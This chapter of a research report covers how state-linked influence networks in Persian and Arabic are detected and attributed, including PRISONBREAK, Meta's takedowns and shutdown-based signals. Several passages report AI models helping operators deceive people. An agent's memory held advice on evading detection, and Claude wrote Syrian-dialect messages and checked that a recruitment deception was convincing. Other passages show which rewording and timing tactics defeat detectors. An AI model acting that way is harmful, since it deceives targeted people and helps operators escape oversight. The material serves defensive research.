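The most thoroughly documented recent network in Persian probably has Israeli backing. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 50 X accounts that posed as ordinary Iranians and urged people to overthrow their government. The Citizen Lab, the University of Toronto research group that produced the study, calls the network PRISONBREAK.

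The name PRISONBREAK refers to events on 23 June 2025, during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran. Between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m., Israeli forces bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. At 12:05, a PRISONBREAK account posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the entrance. International news outlets republished it as real before BBC Persian identified it as fake. From 12:36, the accounts told residents that the area was safe and urged them to go there to free the prisoners. Most of these appeals got almost no attention, but one with a second, professionally edited video got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes.

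The network had been trying to create panic and revolt since the war began. It told Iranians to withdraw their money from cash machines and shared footage of bank queues, some of it apparently AI-generated. It published fake BBC Persian reports and passed off other people's protest videos as its own. In August it shared a song that used AI imitations of three Iranian singers, who had all spent time in prison, to turn a well-known protest anthem into a call for revolution.

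Darren Linvill's team at Clemson University found the first 37 accounts by their behaviour. Almost all the accounts were created in 2023, but 99.5 per cent of the network's posts came after January 2025. Roughly half the accounts used the same obscure email domain. At least three quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site, although most people use X on a phone. Activity followed a normal working day. Analysts could spot these patterns without knowing Persian, but they needed it to recognise the network's imitations of Persian-language media.

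Fittarelli and colleagues considered the Israeli government, or a contractor working closely with it, the most likely operator of PRISONBREAK. They thought a US agency was less likely and another government unlikely. Their main argument is that whoever posted the Evin video during the attack probably knew about the attack in advance.

The timing is suggestive but not conclusive. The video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and a prepared team can generate a short clip faster than that. Fittarelli and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might have made it without advance notice of the strike. But other evidence supports their conclusion. The network escalated its activity on the first day of Israel's campaign, and its working hours fit Israel's time zone, though they also fit those of many nearby countries. Some of the accounts that amplified the network also amplified an account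 that openly promoted friendship between Israelis and Iranians. Of 83 accounts that had reshared one of that account's posts, 70 looked like paid engagement accounts, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK material.

X restricts the account data that might have settled the question. The researchers sent X a list of the accounts on 30 September and had received no reply when they published in October.

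### Other networks in Persian and Arabic

International Business Times UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims* mentions a similar campaign, separate from PRISONBREAK, that the Israeli outlets Haaretz and TheMarker exposed. The influence-for-hire network that Meta traced to people in Israel also directed anti-government messages at Iran and ran campaigns in France, Britain, Australia, the United States and three African countries.

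That network had 1,044 Instagram accounts, 215 Facebook accounts and 4 Pages. Its operators called their method "Mother-Child". The "mothers" were pages posing as local news sources, activists or religious groups, and clusters of automated "children" posted AI-written comments to make the mothers look popular. About 248,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts, though some of these followers may have been fake, given how much of the activity was automated. Meta believes the network served several clients but does not name them or say what language the Iranian material was in.

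According to Anthropic, the operation that used Claude to impersonate an Iranian activist on Telegram was part of a campaign linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. The campaign's operators collected material from more than 500 social media channels and profiled people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They made Persian-speaking AI avatars that looked like ordinary Iranians, and ran Instagram accounts that at first avoided mentioning the MEK.

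The MEK case shows that looking for shared logins or devices can miss a network. The operators shared no account infrastructure and did not visibly coordinate, so a platform might have taken them for unconnected people who happened to agree. They worked through a shared AI agent whose memory files held lists of banned words and approved sources, along with advice on avoiding detection. The Iranian state competes for the same audience, including on domestic apps such as Eitaa that foreign platforms cannot monitor.

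AI can also help operators who do not know the language. In another case from the same report, a user aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to contact possible informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. The user did not know Arabic, so Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. This was intelligence recruitment rather than an influence operation, but the same method would work for a fake persona. Awkward or overly formal Arabic is therefore becoming a less reliable sign of a foreign operator.

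### A comparison from Pakistan

The Pakistani military's network, which posted AI-written English and Urdu, is a useful comparison because Meta did name a state institution, Inter-Services Public Relations, in a case involving an under-resourced language. The network had only 23 Facebook accounts, 8 Pages and 14 Instagram accounts, but about 64,000 accounts followed the Pages.

Its fake Baloch journalists and activists promoted a blog called The Balochistan Diaries, which had its own website and was also on X and YouTube. The operators spent about $3,000 on advertisements, paid mostly in Pakistani rupees. This fits a domestic campaign. A foreign operator trying to look local might have avoided such an obvious payment trail or deliberately imitated it.

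Meta began its investigation after another technology company shared information, which shows that a platform can catch such a network without first detecting its Urdu content. This does not prove that Meta's own tools had missed that content. Meta mentions no posts in Balochi, a language with far fewer resources than Urdu. The operators may have chosen Urdu and English to reach a wider audience, or because their AI tools wrote those languages better than Balochi.

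### Why Gulf governments seldom appear

Anthropic's Emirati case is hard to reconcile with the idea that Gulf governments simply run fewer operations than Iran. The Sudan networks would be even harder to reconcile with it if even a modest share of their 27,000 accounts had Emirati backing. Recent evidence about Saudi Arabia is much thinner, so Saudi activity may have declined since 2020.

The choice of platform may be part of the answer. The three Sudan networks and at least part of the Emirati one were on X. Twitter published the most detailed accounts of Gulf operations in 2019 and 2020, but its regular disclosures of state-backed networks ended after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Meta's investigations of Facebook cannot replace those disclosures.

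The use of contractors is a better supported explanation. Twitter traced Gulf networks to DotDev and Smaat, and the customers in the S2T case remain unidentified. Anthropic observes more generally that hired firms give the people who commission an operation plausible deniability. A company that can identify the contractor but not the client may report the operation as commercial, or under the country where the contractor works. How often this conceals a Gulf client is unknown.

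Detection may be weaker in Arabic, but these cases are only indirect evidence of that. *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* cites the networks' long survival as a possible sign that platforms enforce their rules less strictly in Arabic and other non-English languages. Their survival could also reflect weak enforcement on X in every language. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare how long similar networks last in Arabic and in English.

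Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful about attributing operations to Gulf governments. Microsoft has invested in G42, an Emirati AI company, and OpenAI announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi in 2025. The Intercept (2026) reported that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had invested in Anthropic, though its stake is probably small. Yet three months later Anthropic publicly linked an influence operation to Emirati officials. Meta has likewise attributed an operation to Pakistan's military, so it will name a powerful state body in at least some cases. Companies may still be holding back in other cases, but so far the only evidence for this is that they have a motive.

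Operators can also avoid the AI companies that publish reports by using open-source models. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic has seen users move to such models when its safeguards or bans became too inconvenient. That observation concerned surveillance, but propagandists have the same option. Institutions in Abu Dhabi have released open models that work in Arabic, such as Falcon and Jais. Whether anyone uses them for influence operations is unknown.

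## Behavioural signals: finding accounts that act together

Behavioural detection is based on the assumption that people who do not know each other act independently. Strangers often share the same big news story but rarely the same twenty obscure links, so investigators look for accounts whose actions overlap more than chance can explain. Software can compare many of these actions without analysing the text, so the approach seems well suited to Arabic and Persian, although language still affects the results at several points. Real communities can also look like fake networks, because their members act together too.

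### Building a coordination network

An investigator first lists the links each account shared, the posts it reposted, the hashtags it used and the times it posted, then builds a separate network for each kind of action. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) set out the general method for Twitter, and *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) later applied much the same steps to a video platform.

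Rare actions count for more than common ones. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, give each item $j$, such as a link, the weight

$$w_j = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N}{n_j}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of accounts in the dataset and $n_j$ is the number that used the item. They multiply this weight by $c_{aj}$, the number of times account $a$ used the item, to get $x_{aj} = c_{aj}w_j$. Analysts call this weighting TF-IDF. It turns each account into a list of numbers, one per item, and the similarity of accounts $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

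$$s_{ab} = \frac{\sum_j x_{aj}\,x_{bj}}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_{aj}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j x_{bj}^2}}$$

The score is 0 if the accounts have no item in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.

Suppose a dataset of 1,000 accounts includes four called Ali, Bahar, Cyrus and Dara. The table shows how often each of the four shared each of five links.

| Link | Accounts sharing it | Weight | Ali | Bahar | Cyrus | Dara |
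|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page news story | 500 | 1.10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Obscure political article | 10 | 4.62 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second obscure article | 10 | 4.62 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe | 10 | 4.62 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Football club's page | 10 | 4.62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ali and Bahar have the two obscure articles in common, so the top of the fraction is 4.62² + 4.62², or about 42.6. The bottom is 6.62 × 6.53, or about 43.2, so their similarity is 0.99. Cyrus and Dara have only the front-page story in common, so their similarity is 1.10² / (4.74 × 4.74), or 0.05. Without the weights, they would have scored 0.5 for a match that means little. Ali scores 0.04 with Cyrus and with Dara, and Bahar scores 0 with both.

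The investigator then sets a threshold, say 0.7, and discards every pair below it, which leaves only Ali and Bahar. The full dataset has 499,500 pairs to compare, and the remaining pairs form clusters when they share an account. If Bahar also matches a fifth account, all three belong to the same cluster. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer genuine users but misses more operators. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* kept only the most suspicious 0.5 per cent of links between accounts.

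### When a high score means little

A fixed threshold wrongly treats busy and quiet accounts alike. Two people who each share hundreds of popular links will have many of them in common, even if they have never heard of each other.

To measure how much overlap chance produces, Silva and colleagues simulated accounts that were as active as the real ones but picked items at random, in proportion to their popularity. They ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of activity levels and counted how often the simulated accounts were at least as similar as the real pair. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1 per cent of the simulations reached that score for the quieter pair, which made its similarity suspicious, but more than 90 per cent did for the busier pair. For pairs of equally active accounts, the typical chance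 similarity rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 at 500.

### Results on Iranian and Gulf operations

Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, made the comparison from which much recent work starts. They used 49 million tweets from operations that Twitter had attributed to six countries or groups of countries, along with tweets by genuine users who had discussed the same subjects at the same time. They built five networks and counted what share of each operation's accounts appeared in them:

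| Network | Iran | Egypt and UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the same links | 61% | 89% |
| Reposting the same posts | 62% | 76% |
| Quickly reposting the same accounts | 22% | 11% |
| Using the same sequence of hashtags | 25% | 70% |
| Posting similar text | 64% | 81% |
| All five combined | 87% | 96% |

Accounts in an operation did different jobs, so no single kind of action exposed them all. For example, Iranian operators seldom repeated sequences of hashtags, while Egyptian and Emirati operators often did.

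Genuine users also appear in these networks, so an account's presence in one does not mean that a detector would pick it out. The AUC is a common measure of how well a detector separates operators from genuine users. It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen operator above a randomly chosen genuine user, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With thresholds from earlier research, the five networks had average AUCs between 0.47 and 0.61. Tuning the thresholds raised these to between 0.52 and 0.72.

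Luceri and colleagues got better results by scoring accounts on their position in the network instead of their single strongest match. They used eigenvector centrality, which is high for an account with many links to other well-connected accounts. An operator who is moderately similar to fifty colleagues then stands out more than two friends who happen to be very similar to each other. Using centrality raised precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to an operation, by an average of 0.42 with little loss of recall. In the combined network, the average AUC was 0.83.

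The genuine users contributed at most 100 tweets each, far fewer than many operators, which may have made the groups easier to separate. Silva and colleagues later got much more uneven results with links, reposts and hashtags. The method that did best on average had an AUC of 0.88 for the UAE's operation, but 0.76, 0.63, 0.60 and 0.34 for four Iranian ones. The last figure is worse than guessing, because genuine users looked more coordinated than the operators. That dataset has 209 operator accounts and 16,885 genuine ones, the same numbers Luceri and colleagues list for Iran, so both teams probably studied the same accounts.

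These scores also leave out accounts with too little activity to compare. Silva and colleagues could score 2,822 of the 3,658 Emirati accounts, but only 861 of the 3,598 accounts (24 per cent) in the four Iranian datasets. The method could not assess Iranian accounts that rarely reposted or used popular hashtags, whatever language they posted in.

### Where language matters

Software can compare accounts by their timing, reposts and shared links without any language tools. It matches timestamps, post IDs and web addresses, which work the same way for Sorani as for English.

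Hashtags are a partial exception. Software can match them letter by letter without understanding them, but Arabic and Persian keyboards produce different character codes for some letters that look the same. Unless the software corrects for this, it may count two identical-looking hashtags as different. Under letter-by-letter matching, an operation that runs one slogan in Arabic, English and Persian will also look like three unrelated campaigns.

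Text similarity depends much more on language. The usual tool is an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A multilingual model does this for many languages, so it can match a post with its translation. Other steps in the analysis can still treat languages differently. Luceri and colleagues ignored tweets that had fewer than four words left after cleaning. Arabic attaches "and", "the" and many pronouns to neighbouring words, so the same rule may exclude more short posts in Arabic than in English.

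*Unveiling Behavioral Differences in Bilingual Information Operations* (Yi, 2025) shows how a similarity threshold shared across languages can fail. Yi built networks from the web domains, hashtags and text of 588,839 English tweets and the same number of Spanish tweets about the 2024 US election. The Spanish tweets scored as more similar to one another, so Yi raised the text threshold from 0.90 for English to 0.95 for Spanish. Even then, the Spanish text network had 14,280 links between accounts, compared with 4,058 in the English one.

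This has at least three possible explanations. More Spanish accounts may have been coordinating, more of them may have posted news headlines, or the embedding model may place Spanish sentences closer together. Yi flagged 72 suspected operators in English and 61 in Spanish, but could not measure accuracy because there were no labelled accounts to check them against. The study was a two-week project that Yi calls work in progress. It still gives a good reason not to reuse an English threshold for Arabic or Persian, where the scores may not mean the same thing.

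Researchers often collect posts by keyword, so language can also exclude accounts before any comparison begins. A list of English and Russian keywords will find few Persian accounts, even if the later steps would work well on them.

### What AI rewriting removes

Copy-and-paste detection worked because an operator with, say, a hundred accounts and three writers had to reuse text, and the repetition exposed the accounts. With a language model, the same operator can generate different text for every account.

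Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured the effect in *TeleTwin*. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, many of which covered the Gaza war and the conflict between Israel and Iran. They then inserted AI-written campaigns into their copy of the data, so they knew exactly which channels were fake.

Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. Each channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. It also posted the campaign's message, usually four times a day. The messages were fictional, such as rumours about a new humanitarian corridor. Antonakaki and Ioannidis made 20 campaigns by varying the wording, timing, links, number of channels and period, and generated each one three times. The table gives the AUC of five detectors on six campaigns, each with ten channels.

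| Campaign | Identical text | Same link | Same two minutes | Similar words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Half English, half Russian, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
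| Vague claims, reworded, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague claims in each channel's own voice, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The search for identical text failed when campaigns reworded their posts, the timing detector failed when they spread the posts over six hours, and the link detector failed when they left out the link. Multilingual embeddings found every campaign that posted its message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian.

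They did much worse on quiet campaigns, although the AUCs of 0.94 and 0.87 look high. Genuine channels outnumbered campaign channels by almost twenty to one, and a few of the genuine ones were extremely similar to each other. Among the ten most suspicious channels, an analyst would have found an average of one campaign channel in the first quiet campaign and usually none in the second.

Staggering posts or dropping links can make an influence operation less effective, although Antonakaki and Ioannidis argue that an operator can do both, and reword posts, with no drawback. They are right about rewording. But Storm-2035 ran websites and needed people to visit them, which is hard without links. PRISONBREAK's appeals to go to Evin Prison made sense only during the attack, so its operators could hardly have spread them over a day. An operator who wants to push a post up a platform's rankings also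 needs many accounts to repost it, and AI rewriting does not hide who reposted what. Making all three changes suits operators who only want to repeat an opinion.

The tests included no Arabic, Persian or Hebrew channels. Matching English with Russian is encouraging, but the embedding model may do less well on a Gulf dialect or on Arabic typed in Latin letters.

In a second, more worrying experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis used a language model to simulate 100 real channels and placed campaigns among them. Every detector failed, and none had an AUC above 0.63, mainly because the simulated genuine channels wrote so much alike. Their typical similarity score was about 40 times that of the real channels. If ordinary users increasingly write with AI, real platforms could become more like this simulation.

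Some researchers are looking for traces that AI adds to an account's behaviour. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had four small models play eight political personas in English-language debates and found that the personas were very stable. A person's tone varies with mood and subject, so an account whose tone never varies might be automated. This detector is a proposal, and operators could respond by telling the model to be less consistent.

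Changes in an account's behaviour over time may also reveal coordination. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) treats such changes as evidence in their own right, and notes that coordinated accounts now adjust their posting intervals and language to resemble genuine communities. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) describe accounts that built a following with Scottish landscapes and criticism of the British government, then switched to pro-Iranian messages. Dozens of supposedly unrelated accounts changed subject within the same few days, a pattern that could help identify them however well a model wrote the new posts.

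### Does Meta's record show that behavioural detection still works?

In its August 2026 report, Meta concluded that "behavioral detection approaches remain effective" against operations that use AI. All the networks in the report used some AI, and Meta identified them through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis.

Meta can only describe the networks it caught, so its report would look the same if AI had helped another twenty escape. The record shows that AI does not make a network undetectable, but it doesn't show what share of networks Meta catches.

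Meta's conclusion also combines several kinds of evidence. The Iranian network aimed at Africa used proxy addresses and clean devices to avoid technical connections between its accounts, but Meta still caught it. Meta may have detected it from the accounts' behaviour or from one technical mistake by the operators.

A case in the same report's section on fraud provides stronger support. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to let them age before use. Dormant accounts contain little text to analyse, so Meta presumably relied on other traces. A network that buys such accounts could therefore lose them before posting anything in Urdu or Arabic.

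Networks that outsiders find on their own would allow a fairer test. If outside researchers found 20 such networks and Meta's systems had already flagged 15 of them, Meta's recall for networks of that kind would be roughly 75 per cent. The Pakistani military's network, which Meta began to investigate after another company's tip, would belong in such a sample. Meta doesn't publish a figure like this for any language. It expects defenders' general advantage over people who misuse AI to be temporary.

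### Iran's internet shutdowns as a natural experiment

Most tests of behavioural detection depend on a platform's own labels. Iran's internet shutdowns offered an independent check, because accounts presented as Scottish but run from Iran should stop posting when Iran goes offline.

Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells disinformation detection, analysed posts on X about Scottish independence in May and June 2025 and judged 26 per cent of the profiles to be fake. It found that these accounts stopped posting for 16 days from 13 June, when Israel began its strikes on Iran, and came back with more anti-Israel and pro-Iranian content. The UK Defence Journal separately followed some of the accounts and found that all of them stopped posting during Iran's internet blackout and resumed after connections returned.

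Schneier (2025) remarked in *Iranian Blackout Affected Misinformation Campaigns* that silence during the blackout was one way to identify fake accounts. A reader objected that a single event is not proof, which was a fair criticism at the time. The dates also do not match exactly. The UK Defence Journal puts the blackout at 13 to 25 June, but a 16-day silence from 13 June lasts until 28 June. The war began on 13 June too, so the operators may have stopped because of the bombing rather than the lost connection. That would still place them in Iran, because Israeli strikes would not have stopped people in Glasgow from posting.

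The second shutdown greatly weakened the objection. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) dates it to 8–18 January, when Iran had domestic unrest but was not at war. Pro-independence accounts on X fell silent again, according to a report in The Times that The New Arab summarises. The Jerusalem Post, citing The Telegraph, adds that the accounts that went quiet in January had also gone quiet in June.

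The strength of this evidence depends on how many genuine users stopped posting over the same days. Cyabra counted about 1,300 fake profiles, or 26 per cent of the total, which leaves roughly 3,700 others. If 5 per cent of those took a break during the 16 days in June, the test would wrongly flag 185 people. If each of them also had an independent 5 per cent chance of taking a break in January, only about nine would have been silent both times. The real number would be higher, because people who seldom post are likely to miss both periods. The test is therefore much more reliable for accounts that normally post every day.

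Exact outage times would make this signal stronger. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* records that traffic fell by nearly 90 per cent between 16:30 and 17:00 UTC on 8 January and reached almost zero around 18:45, with brief periods of connection the next day. If an account that claimed to be Scottish stopped posting at 16:50 and reappeared during one of those periods, a holiday would be an unlikely explanation.

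Before the shutdowns, Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, which first spotted PRISONBREAK, had already attributed a network of false British personas on X to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). That attribution and the two silences are strong evidence that many of these accounts operated from Iran. They do not confirm that a quarter of the people discussing Scottish independence were Iranian agents, because Cyabra's 26 per cent is its own estimate of fake profiles, which could be run from anywhere.

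A third shutdown showed that looking for accounts that go silent misses some that keep posting. Iran went offline again on 28 February 2026, at the start of US and Israeli military operations, and connectivity fell to about 4 per cent of normal. Clemson Media Forensics Hub (2026) then disclosed at least 62 accounts affiliated with the IRGC, with personas in places such as Scotland, Ireland, Texas and Chile. According to The Jerusalem Post, accounts in this network on Instagram and Bluesky switched from Scottish politics to the war in early March, during the shutdown. Metadata linked eight of the nine Instagram accounts to Iran.

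Not everyone in Iran loses internet access at the same time during a shutdown. Filter.Watch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Irans 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes a two-tier system of approved users and services in January. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) found that many networks that seemed to survive were using foreign routes that bypassed the point where the state cut traffic. IRGC operators are likely candidates for privileged access. If they have it, the accounts that went silent in January may have belonged to contractors without it, or the operators may have obtained it only afterwards. Posting through a shutdown therefore doesn't clear an account of suspicion.

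Persian-language accounts that claim to be in Iran deserve attention when they keep posting as usual during a shutdown, rather than go silent, because ordinary people there also go offline. Going by the UK Defence Journal's dates, PRISONBREAK's supposed Iranians were posting from a desktop website during the June blackout. That would have been a useful clue, though some real Iranians stay online through satellite connections or approved networks. The signal is also hard to use elsewhere, because it requires a national shutdown, and no comparable one has exposed operators in the Gulf.

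### Real movements also act together

Coordination often involves no deception. Fan groups tell their members to post a hashtag at a set hour, activists circulate ready-made messages, and after Mahsa Amini died in custody in 2022, huge numbers of real people inside and outside Iran repeated her name as a hashtag. A coordination network shows only how similarly accounts behave, while Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) also requires false identities.

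The method finds such groups wherever people argue about politics, because strong supporters of a party naturally repost the same politicians. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) applied it to the 10,782 most active retweeters in the debate before Britain's 2019 election and found several coordinated communities. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) trained a classifier to tell state operations from ordinary group activity. The classifier worked well on familiar patterns but was less accurate on legitimate communities or new kinds of campaigns.

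In a mostly English dataset, the weighting formula can also make ordinary speakers of a smaller language look coordinated simply because they read the same news. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 accounts in the earlier example read Kurdish, and that 10 of them share the day's main story from a Kurdish news site. The formula gives that link a weight of 4.62, as if it were obscure. Among Kurdish readers alone, the weight would be $\ln(1 + 20/10)$, or 1.10, the same as the front-page story. Calculating the weights separately for each language would reduce the problem, if the dataset has enough accounts in that language.

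Comparing suspected accounts with genuine users is the best general protection against false positives. Earlier researchers had reported that thirteen states were coordinating their influence operations with one another. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) re-examined that claim with data on 26 campaigns and on genuine users who had discussed the same topics. They ran 197 tests of whether accounts from different states' operations interacted with or resembled each other more than the genuine users did.

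Accounts from Qatar's operation had seemed closely connected to those from Egypt's and the UAE's, but none of the results was statistically significant. The p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies, so the difference from genuine users could easily be chance. Rival governments and ordinary people were all arguing about the same crisis, which produces plenty of contact. The study does not rule out cooperation, particularly as its Qatari data included only 29 operators, but the apparent connection is no longer evidence of it. Without the comparison with genuine users, the same pattern could have been mistaken for an alliance between governments that had cut ties with each other.

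Detectors wrongly flag some political groups more often than others. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their embedding detector to catch 80 per cent of the channels in the quiet campaign that used each channel's own voice. It then wrongly flagged 27 per cent of genuine channels aligned with Iran, 16 per cent of pro-Russian ones, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab ones and no Israeli ones. By contrast, the detector that compared words wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the June 2025 war. Some of these groups are small, so the percentages are uncertain. Channels that relay the same few sources, as state-aligned outlets and news aggregators do, were most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

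When a campaign persuades real users, a detector can also mistake them for members of it. In the simulation, the people running some genuine channels repeated the campaign's claims in their own words after reading them, and the detector flagged several of these channels as part of the campaign. Banning those channels would punish people the operators had deceived.

Diaspora users can also be wrongly flagged, since many write in two languages and follow politics in two countries. In Yi's study, 53 of the 72 suspected English-language operators also posted in Spanish, while none of the 61 Spanish-language suspects posted in English. Yi warns that treating bilingual posting as a sign of coordination could lead to harmful mistakes. An Iranian in Los Angeles who posts the same appeal in Persian and English at an agreed hour can match a fake account on every behavioural measure. To tell them apart,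 an investigator needs evidence of who controls the account, or a reviewer who can judge whether the person behind it is real.

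## Traces left by servers, devices and payments

Evidence of who controls an account usually comes from technical records. An operator has to log in from a device with an internet (IP) address, and may also register a phone number, rent a web server or pay for advertisements. Rewording a network's posts with a language model does not change which phone they were uploaded from.

Outsiders can see only some of these traces, and unconnected people sometimes share them for innocent reasons.

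| Trace | What suggests a link | Who can see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login address | Several accounts connect from one IP address | The platform or model provider | A shared VPN, office or mobile network |
| Device | Several accounts use one phone or browser | The platform | A family phone or an internet café |
| Phone number | Several accounts register one number | The platform and the phone company | A number that has changed owners |
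| Advertising payment | Accounts share a card, or pay in an unexpected currency | The platform and the payment company | An agency with several clients |
| Web hosting | Several sites use one server | Anyone with a domain lookup tool | A host with many customers |
| Analytics tag | Several sites send visitor statistics to one account | Anyone who reads the page's code | A copied page |
| Website template | Several sites have the same plugins and layout | Anyone | A popular design |

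An analytics tag is a short piece of code that lets a service such as Google Analytics count a site's visitors. It contains an ID for the owner's account, so two sites with the same ID normally report to the same person.

Phone numbers and currencies are weaker clues, because operators can choose them to support a false identity. In March 2026, Meta described a Chinese network that posed as Taiwanese and paid for advertisements partly in Taiwan dollars, probably to look legitimate. Iranian networks often leave little payment evidence. The early-stage network in the same report bought no advertisements, and the larger one aimed at Azerbaijan spent only about $400, mostly in euros. This fits Meta's finding that some of the larger network's operators lived in Germany, but people in many other countries also use euros.

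### How Meta tied Endless Mayfly to the IUVM

Endless Mayfly is the Citizen Lab's name for a long-running Iranian operation built around fake news websites. Meta attributed it to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) in its December 2025 *Adversarial Threat Report*. The United States has sanctioned IUVM as an organisation that Iran's Revolutionary Guards own or control. Meta's attribution covers activity from 2013 up to the websites aimed at the 2024 US election, which Microsoft and OpenAI had reported as Storm-2035.

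The trail began with Liberty Front Press, a network of supposed news outlets and civil society groups that Meta removed in 2018. Some early sites in the operation had addresses that were slight misspellings of real ones, including that of Al-Ittihad, an Emirati newspaper. Later sites had their own brands, and at least two of them addressed Turkish readers. Meta connected the sites through four kinds of evidence:

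1. For years, the operation relied on a small Iranian hosting provider and a limited range of IP addresses.
2. In early 2024, many of the sites moved at the same time from their old addresses to a new set. Meta thinks the operators wanted to hide servers that investigators had already identified, but the move revealed which sites belonged together.
3. The newer sites ran on WordPress, a common program for building websites, and reused analytics tags, plugins and footer formats.
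4. Public searches showed that this combination was extremely rare. They also led to an Iranian web designer who had operated a core part of Liberty Front Press, and whom Meta connected to the sites aimed at the 2024 election.

Any one site could be on the shared host by coincidence, because even a small provider has unrelated customers. Coincidence is less likely for a site that claims to be American, since few American publishers would choose an Iranian host. The simultaneous move is stronger evidence, unless the provider moved all its customers at once. An investigator could check whether unrelated sites on the same servers moved too, but Meta does not mention doing so.

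The analytics tags are probably the best evidence that the same people ran the newer sites. Someone who copies a whole web page can copy its tag by accident, but the visitor statistics then go to the original owner, so a competent publisher would soon replace it. Shared plugins are weak evidence by themselves. Suppose one WordPress site in 20 uses a certain plugin, one in 50 uses another and one in 1,000 has a certain footer. If these choices are independent, only one site in a million has all three. But if the footer comes from a template that includes both plugins, the figure is one in 1,000. Meta's search for other sites with the same combination is therefore more informative than multiplying the frequencies.

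The designer is a strong link between 2018 and 2024 because they had helped run the earlier operation. Having built both sites would not alone show that the same organisation owned them, since web designers often work for several clients.

This evidence connects the websites to each other and to Iran more clearly than it connects them to the IUVM. For the link to the IUVM, Meta cites several lines of evidence from its own investigations and public sources but does not set them out. OpenAI had earlier found that one ChatGPT account had written for both a Storm-2035 website and the IUVM, which independently supports the link. Together, the two findings make the attribution convincing, although outsiders can check only the part based on public websites.

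### Proxies, separate devices and hired freelancers

The operators of all three Iranian networks in Meta's August 2026 report used proxies, which are servers that pass on a user's traffic so that the platform records a different address. The operators targeting Africa and Azerbaijan were also careful with their devices, and those targeting Americans connected only through US and Canadian addresses. Meta still found links between all three networks and people in Iran.

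It does not say what those links were, citing only the general mix of behavioural and technical signals that it credits for every network in the report and considers "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI". For the early-stage network that Meta removed in late 2025, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, mentions coordinated behaviour and connections to Iranian operations that Meta already knew about. Meta has good reason to be vague, since operators could correct any mistake it described, but without more detail nobody outside the company can judge how strong the links were.

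An investigator may need only one lapse in an operator's use of proxies and separate devices, and operators who log in thousands of times over several months have thousands of chances to make one.

An operator can hide its location by hiring local people, whose addresses, phones and payments are genuinely local. In December 2025, Meta described freelance social media managers in several African countries who ran pages promoting Russian interests, probably without knowing who was behind the work. Their network spent about $107,300 on advertisements, mostly in US dollars, South African rand and Nigerian naira. Meta could trace the technical records only to the freelancers and had to infer a common client from their posts. The freelancers ran nearly identical advertisements, often within two days of each other, and disguised words in the same ways, such as by writing "fr@nce". A Gulf government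 that hired freelancers in Khartoum or Baghdad would be just as hard to trace, and investigators would need to recognise the same tricks in Arabic.

### X's country labels

In November 2025, X introduced a profile page called "About this account", which gave outsiders a rare look at a platform's location data. The page shows the country or region where an account is based and the app or app store through which it connects. X says it infers the information from a user's "aggregated IP addresses", according to Social Media Today. The investigator Benjamin Strick told AFP that before this, researchers could show that some profiles were fake but could hardly ever see where they were run from (*Based in US or Nigeria?*, Oman Observer).

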